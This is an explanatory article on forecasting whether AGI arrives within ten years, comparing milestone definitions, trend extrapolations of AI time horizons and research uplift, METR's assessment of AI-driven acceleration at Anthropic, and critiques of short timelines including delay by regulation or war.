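# Forecasting AGI within ten years: conditions for a short timeline, and delay by regulation, war or other catastrophe

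## What a ten-year AGI forecast states and on what conditions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Cognitive work is roughly what a person can do at a desk, such as writing software, preparing accounts or planning an experiment. Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use "AGI" to mean different things.

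A usable forecast includes a milestone, a date, a probability and the conditions that the forecaster assumes. "AGI is about ten years away" has only an undefined milestone and a rough date, so nobody could later show it to be right or wrong. A complete ten-year forecast made in late 2026 could be "a 60% chance, by the end of 2036, of an AI that can do any office job as well as a skilled employee, provided that no war or law interrupts the research".

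### Four definitions and one test case

Four definitions matter most for reading current forecasts. They differ on price, manual work, and whether the system must be on sale or in use.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and forecasters with strong track records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so their dates include the time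 experts need to notice it and be convinced.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, forecast a milestone they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that these are cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and that the system need only be able to automate remote work "given adequate resources". There is no price limit, and the company that built the system need not have released it.

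In surveys, AI researchers are usually asked to forecast "high-level machine intelligence". For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and defined the milestone as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Taken literally, "every task" includes wiring a house as well as drafting a contract. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is the advantage, such as jury service, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

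The most demanding of the four is "transformative AGI". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took it from an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. The organisers meant AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpret "human cost" as $25 an hour, including a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. They also take the contest to mean systems already deployed at scale, which makes cheap and capable robots a necessary step.

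One example shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose a company builds an AI that does every office job better than the best people in the field but cannot do manual work. The company sells access at 50 times a human wage.

| Milestone | Manual work required? | Highest cost allowed | Must be on sale or in use? | Does the expensive office AI qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | No | Five times human labour | On sale | No: too expensive |
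| TED-AI | No | No limit | No | Yes |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | Below human labour | No | No: too expensive, and no manual work |
| Transformative AGI | Yes | $25 an hour | In use at scale | No: too expensive, no manual work, and too little use |

This system would also meet the plain definition of AGI as AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, because that definition sets no price limit. If the price halved every year, the same AI would come within LEAP's limit after a little over three years and cost no more than a person after nearly six. It would still fail the two definitions that include manual work. Forecasters who agreed on every technical fact could therefore give dates several years apart and all be right.

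Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly exclude from transformative AGI conversational systems that are as intelligent as people and can write best-selling books and advise governments, but need outsized computing resources to run. Their estimate of under 1% therefore concerns cheap labour at scale, and readers can infer little from it about the chance of TED-AI.

Some people hold that AGI has already arrived. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) records that claim alongside the view that AGI is decades away, and attributes part of the confusion to the lack of a shared threshold. It sorts the proposed milestones by whether AI matches people at AI research, at the non-physical side of science, at all cognitive work, or at all work including manual work. Someone who defines AGI as AI that equals a typical worker in many occupations can say that it exists without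 contradicting someone who expects TED-AI in 2035.

### Median, mode and the chance by a date

Careful forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and then summarise that distribution. The invented forecast below shows three common summaries.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
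| 2029 | 14% | 31% |
| 2030 | 11% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032 | 6% | 56% |
| 2033 | 5% | 61% |
| 2034 | 4% | 65% |
| 2035 | 3% | 68% |
| 2036 | 3% | 71% |
| Later or never | 29% | |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2029. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, here the end of 2031. The probability by a date is the running total in the right-hand column, which is 71% for the end of 2036.

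The median comes after the mode because the forecast has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive before the present, so there is little room on the early side of the peak, but it could arrive decades after the peak if some necessary method proves hard to find. This forecaster gives only a 31% chance of AGI by the end of the most likely year, so the other 19 points needed to reach the median must come from later years. Real forecasts are skewed in the same way. In an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The rise from 50% to 90% takes 35 years, about twice as long as the rise from 10% to 50%.

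So a person who says "most likely 2029" and a person who says "median 2031" may hold the same view. A median also doesn't determine the probability of AGI within ten years. Another forecaster could share the 2031 median but give almost no probability to dates long after that, which might put the chance by the end of 2036 at 95% instead of 71%. A median later than 2036 means the ten-year probability is below 50%, but it could be 45% or 5%.

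People answer differently when asked for the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 50% than when asked for the chance by a given year, though the two questions are equivalent in principle. Respondents' answers put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives the more accurate answer. "What is the chance by the end of 2036?" is a fixed-year question, which tends to draw later forecasts.

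### No-slowdown and all-in forecasts

Many AGI forecasts are conditional. A no-slowdown forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows the research and that no catastrophe interrupts it. An all-in forecast includes the chance of regulation, war, financial collapse and other disruption. Separating the two is useful because they require different knowledge. An engineer may judge the trend in AI capabilities well but have no special insight into whether Congress will regulate AI or whether a war will start over Taiwan.

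The conditions in actual forecasts are looser than these definitions. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which does not mention war or a market crash. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". That clearly rules out nuclear war, but each respondent had to decide whether a strict licensing law would count as a disruption.

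The assumption that science continues undisrupted may matter a good deal. Grace and colleagues included it when they asked about high-level machine intelligence, for which the even-odds date was 2047. They left it out when they asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds close to the same milestone, and the even-odds date was 2116. Respondents who expected serious disruption could conceivably account for some of the gap, but the questions also differed in wording and in what came before them, and nobody has established the cause.

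Allyn-Feuer and Sanders build their forecast by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. The five that concern technology and production multiply to about 1.1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), AI systems that advise delay (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depression (95%). These multiply to about 38%, which brings the total down to 0.4%. The risk of derailment therefore cuts the forecast by more than half, but the total is very low mainly because of the technical steps and the high bar for what counts as AGI. They set the risks of regulation and war higher than they otherwise would because they expect a world close to AGI to be more alarmed and more dangerous.

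*Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, a December 2026 post by Oscar, makes a much smaller adjustment. "Pacing" means slowing AI development on purpose, whether by law or voluntarily. Oscar combined a forecasting panel's estimates of such delays with the AI Futures Project's TED-AI dates, and the median date became seven to nine months later. The result is still only partly all-in, because it leaves out war and financial collapse. It also assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far. The median can shift by only months even if a minority of cases have delays of years, because those cases mainly lengthen the right tail of the forecast.

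### Delay to a capability and delay to its use

A delay is how much later a milestone comes because of some event. Its length depends on whether the milestone is the existence of a capability or its use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three milestones: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on the economy or on security. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because their forecasts concern different milestones.

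The gaps between these stages vary widely. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software spreads faster than electric motors, but laws can delay its use after the engineering is finished.

If a law forbids companies to sell any new frontier model until a regulator has approved it, and approval takes two years, companies can still train and test models in the meantime. The law delays AGI in LEAP's sense, which requires a product on the market, and transformative AGI, which requires use at scale, but it need not delay TED-AI. A cap on the computing power that companies may use for research slows the work that produces the capability, so it can delay all four milestones. The effects of the two kinds of rule overlap somewhat, because a long ban on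 sales also cuts the revenue that pays for research. Even so, anyone who adds two years to a forecast "for regulation" has to say what the rule would stop people from doing.

### The order of the steps and two common errors

The order in which a forecaster works affects the answer. The forecaster first defines the milestone, because the definition determines whether a ban on sales counts as a delay. The forecaster then estimates a date assuming no slowdown, checks whether investment, hardware and new methods can sustain the pace, and compares the result with other forecasters' estimates, weighted by their records. It makes sense to estimate how likely regulation, war or a pandemic is, and how long each would delay research, only after these steps. A three-year delay could push AGI past the end of 2036 if it would otherwise have come in 2035, but not if it would have come in 2028. Finally,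 the forecaster combines the estimates into one probability.

The most common error is to compare forecasts of different milestones, which can happen even when the milestones share an abbreviation. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, "HLMI" stands for human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI better than humans at every cognitive task, and the participants' median was 2030. Grace and colleagues use "HLMI" for high-level machine intelligence, which must also be cheaper than human workers and, if the definition is read literally, able to do manual work. Comparing the 2030 median with their forecast of 2047 overstates how much the two groups disagree about the technology.

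The same mistake is easy to make with dates for partial milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A system could reach that milestone and still be poor at most other office work. Forecasters who use the same definitions can still disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

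The other error is to read a conditional forecast as an unconditional one. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. A heading in the institute's own post gives the 2050 date without the condition. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is also conditional. It assumes that nobody substantially slows the research, so the overall chance is lower if a slowdown is possible.

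## Estimating when AGI would arrive if nothing slowed the research

A forecast that assumes nothing slows the research usually starts with a measurement of what AI can do now and extends its growth trend until it reaches a chosen milestone. The methods below range from a single trend line to a simulation in which AI speeds up its own development. Most forecast the automation of AI research, where measurements are most plentiful. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster has to add the time needed to extend those abilities to the rest of cognitive work.

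### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the most widely used trend, which tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

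The horizon measures how hard a task is, and is a poor guide to how long the AI spends on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. An example of a long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

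*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Earlier growth was slower. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and about 4.3 months (131 days) for models released since 2023.

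Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2), or a little over nine months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table gives the results for longer targets and for the older doubling time.

| Target horizon at 50% success | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 3.6 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
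|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three working years | 7.8 | March 2029 | June 2031 |

Nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to AGI. Forecasters have had to guess even for the Automated Coder milestone, which covers only programming. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project first set the requirement at a three-year horizon at 80% success. In April 2026 he cut it to one year because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). On the fast trend, that change moves the date nearly six months earlier. The table uses 50% horizons, which are longer than 80% horizons, so models would meet Kokotajlo's requirement later than the table shows for the same length. If a model's 80% horizon were a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, the difference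 would be about eight months.

In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote that it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job for three years entirely alone, or only with the usual feedback from a manager. METR can't tell from its measurements, because none of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a human. Kwa also thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since there would be no task length at which it began to fail where people succeed.

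A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so if Kwa is right, the doublings must eventually get faster. Suppose the next one takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The times then add up to 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in late 2029. If each doubling takes only 2% less time, the total is 180 months and the date is 2041. A year or two of observations could hardly distinguish these cases. Kwa notes that changing the equivalent setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

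The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while plausible systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such checks can't make up for missing data, and in the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, the recent trend is wrong too.

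Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always take the same amount of improvement, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models now have horizons longer than 30 minutes, so the older part of the trend is a poor guide to the next part.

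The largest doubt is whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The horizon trend is good evidence that AI will soon handle very long programming tasks, but estimating when AGI will arrive also requires an assumption about AI's judgment, for which there is much less data.

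### The three-parameter uplift model

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 2 in coding means a programmer with AI does two days' work in one. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues proposed forecasting the Automated Coder from uplift. This removes some of the guesswork about horizons, because it is easier to estimate the speed-up at which AI would be worth more than all of a company's programmers than to estimate the horizon at which it would be.

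The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The three inputs are today's uplift, the uplift needed for the Automated Coder, and the doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is 2 now, that the Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

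Each input is uncertain, and the next table changes them one at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | early 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

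The doubling time has the simplest effect: if it doubles, so does the wait. The uplift needed matters least, since raising it from 20 to 32 (the median in the AI Futures Project's full model) adds less than four months.

The evidence on today's uplift is poor. In an experiment, METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but it thinks those figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, which Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* plausibly puts researchers' uplift above 2. But more code isn't the same as more progress, and METR reported in another note that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard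 benchmark's automatic tests.

The five-month doubling time comes partly from the same surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in use at the end of the period was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, the doubling time is right even though the level is wrong, but if they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, the doubling time is wrong too.

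### The AI Futures Model

The uplift model extends a trend without modeling its causes, whereas the AI Futures Model simulates the research. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. A company that doubles its computing power and halves the computing its algorithms need has four times the effective compute. The supply of chips and money determines how fast computing power grows, and researchers produce the gains in efficiency.

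The simulation contains a feedback loop in which AI that writes code faster lets a company run more experiments, and the experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute. The next AI is therefore more capable and speeds up the work further. After coding, AI begins to take over "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. The loop weakens because better algorithms get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because experiments need computing power that AI labour can't replace. In the August version, Lifland and colleagues also required the simulated company to train a new model before it could benefit from improved algorithms, which made very sudden advances less likely.

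The forecaster still has to say how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. The August version offers three ways to set this: time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. Each author weighted the three methods, which gave similar dates. The authors found this surprising and somewhat encouraging. Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were as follows.

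| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters used the same model and data. Their medians differ by a little over two years, but their 90% dates differ by forty. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would not have automated coding by October 2070, even with nothing slowing the research. Kokotajlo gave the same chance that it would not have done so by April 2030. The early dates are close together because they depend on trends that everyone can see, while the late ones depend on how likely each forecaster thinks the trends are to stop.

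A simpler model gave a later central date. In February 2026, Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and, according to his summary in METR's notes, estimated that 99% of AI research and development would be automated in about 2032. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder because it includes deciding what to investigate.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

All these models use the present speed-up of AI research as an input, and until November 2026 outsiders had to infer it from surveys and public results. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, where they reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

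METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more when progress first sped up in late 2025.

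The published evidence is mostly a graph of how Anthropic's models score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of the public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change in the underlying rate. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to sustain.

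dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a mixed explanation matched the points quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Separating the jump from the faster growth matters for forecasting because the faster growth can continue, while a jump from building a larger model may not happen again soon.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists further limits of the estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the treatment of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested that the drop may occur because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

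Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions, so these are an independent judgment, but readers can't check much of the reasoning and have to largely trust the inference that AI is the main cause of the faster progress. METR also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

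### What a twofold speed-up requires

For a company's progress to double, its researchers must become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the uplift in researchers' labour from the overall speed-up. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally accounts for half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast. Compute then contributes 0.5 times the old overall rate, and algorithms contribute 1.5 times the old overall rate. If algorithms normally account for two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the overall speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

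Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, in the sense that

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate of progress requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. The requirement then rises as researchers use up the easier discoveries, so Cotra estimates today's uplift at about 10. Anthropic staff had informally reported about 12.

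An uplift of 10 in this sense is as if every researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day. This differs from giving each researcher nine new colleagues, who would get in one another's way. If uplift is that high, AI has already changed the research process profoundly, and further gains in AI could compound quickly. If it isn't, either progress has sped up less than METR thinks or something other than AI labour is responsible.

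### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's result into an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 for use in their model. The benchmark estimate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the historical rate of 1, and adding 80% of that 0.9 to 1 gives roughly the same figure, 1.72. At that pace, a year brings about 20 months of progress at the old rate.

Their model had made this look very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, the probability of a speed-up that large in November 2026 had been under 4%. They therefore re-estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. The SAR milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

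| Method | Estimated date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

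The last method runs the simulation many times with different settings, discards every run in which AI's contribution doesn't match METR's estimate, and records when SAR arrives in the rest. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later, because the runs that met this condition had been accelerating less sharply.

The runs that survive filtering come from settings that the authors had thought improbable. If they merely misjudged the settings, filtering is the right way to learn from the unexpected result. But if the model has the wrong structure, filtering selects whichever extreme settings happen to match one observation, and the resulting dates may be meaningless. The authors looked for the cause of their error and reached no strong conclusion. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations, several of which give 2027 even though they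 assume no further acceleration from automation.

Overall, the authors judged that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody substantially slowed the research. Their 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends heavily on that date and on TED-AI following soon after. If SAR arrives in September 2027, AI has about four months to progress from AI research to nearly all white-collar work. The methods aren't independent confirmation, because METR's report was the largest influence on the new forecast and several of the methods use Anthropic's own data.

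Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the update went in the right direction but somewhat too far. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50% and says he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### How much of the speed-up AI has caused

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the calculations leave out experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation, but not a large increase in experimental compute. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because it makes sense to give researchers more computing power when AI makes them more productive, and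 it would be strange if Anthropic hadn't done so.

Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself speed up overall progress 1.24 times. If this effect multiplies with the effect of everything else, a total speed-up of 1.9 times leaves about 1.5 times for everything else. So the objection reduces AI's share without eliminating it. It also affects how far the trend can go, because a company can't keep raising experimental compute above trend without more chips and money, whereas AI labour can in principle improve itself.

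Tadepalli also thinks the reported labour uplifts are impossibly high. His example is an uplift of 7, which he had earlier used to explain an overall speed-up of about 1.6. If it were real, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing frontier AI. That figure follows if output grows only with the square root of headcount. Making everyone seven times faster is then worth as much as having 49 times as many people, so about 2% of the staff, working with AI, could match the whole company working without it. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

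OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, this implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli suspects that survey wording explains part of the difference, because a person who readily reports being "12 times" as productive might hesitate to claim a 1,100% improvement.

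The OpenAI figure probably understates AI's total contribution because it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful to programmers. It also comes from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much. The informal polls at Anthropic are weak evidence in the other direction, and METR treated them as such. An overall AI-caused speed-up between 1.1 and 1.7 fits the evidence available to outsiders, and most of the evidence that could narrow the range is in the part that Anthropic removed.

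Suppose that uplift in November 2026 is at the low end, only 1.3, and that uplift minus one doubles every ten months, half as fast as Kokotajlo assumed. The three-parameter model then gives a rough arrival date of late 2031 for the Automated Coder, because uplift minus one has to grow from 0.3 to 19, which takes six doublings. The objection therefore damages a forecast for 2027, but it still leaves five years between the Automated Coder and the end of 2036.

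### From AI research to all cognitive work

Tadepalli's other main objection is to how the AI Futures Model handles the step from SAR to TED-AI. The model treats this step as another stage of AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings TED-AI closer. Many people who expect AGI much later reject that assumption because they think the step depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data from occupations in which success is hard to define and slow to observe. METR's investigation covered only AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but hasn't decided how large it is.

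Mowshowitz disagrees and expects that a company with SAR would use it to build better AI and get TED-AI soon afterwards. An AI researcher better than any human might find ways for AI to learn from much less data, which would make a shortage of examples from fields such as insurance or law matter less. Nobody can test this yet, because no such researcher exists. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks give the sceptics some support, but they describe today's models, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

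For a ten-year forecast, how long the step from SAR to TED-AI takes matters more than whether there is one. If SAR arrives in 2028 and the step takes five years, TED-AI arrives in 2033. For TED-AI to arrive after 2036, the step would have to take more than eight years, or SAR would have to arrive later than 2028.

### Whether self-improvement can sustain itself

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but denies that this will lead to runaway progress. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His main reason is that each advance takes more resources than the last, so better AI may be necessary just to keep progress at its present pace.

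Suppose that a one-unit improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement of r units, which produces r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total improvement is 1 ÷ (1 − r) units. If r is 1 or more, each improvement is at least as large as the one before. A feedback loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has r between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only 11% to 25% to each initial improvement.

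One of Naam's arguments, made before METR's report appeared, was that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. A doubling of progress at Anthropic weakens that argument, although even a real speed-up can fade. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and AGI doesn't require a runaway loop. The straight-line extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues assumes no further acceleration and still puts SAR in 2027. If Naam is right, the main effect would be a longer gap between SAR and much stronger systems.

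In a later criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap was likely, because METR has always said that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work. If the gap stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would lag behind the tests by about 18 months at OpenAI (about five doublings at the current pace) and 19 months at Google. However, Naam reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and METR's trend will become a steadily worse guide to when AGI will arrive.

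### Conflicting evidence from Google DeepMind

Evidence from other companies could show whether Anthropic is exceptional. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

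Tadepalli sees DeepMind's recent success as evidence that AI-driven research is not yet decisive. If it were, he argues, DeepMind should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic because its internal models were weaker. Instead, its new Gemini models caught up, or nearly caught up, on public benchmarks. He grants that the other two companies may still have stronger unreleased models, which would weaken this evidence.

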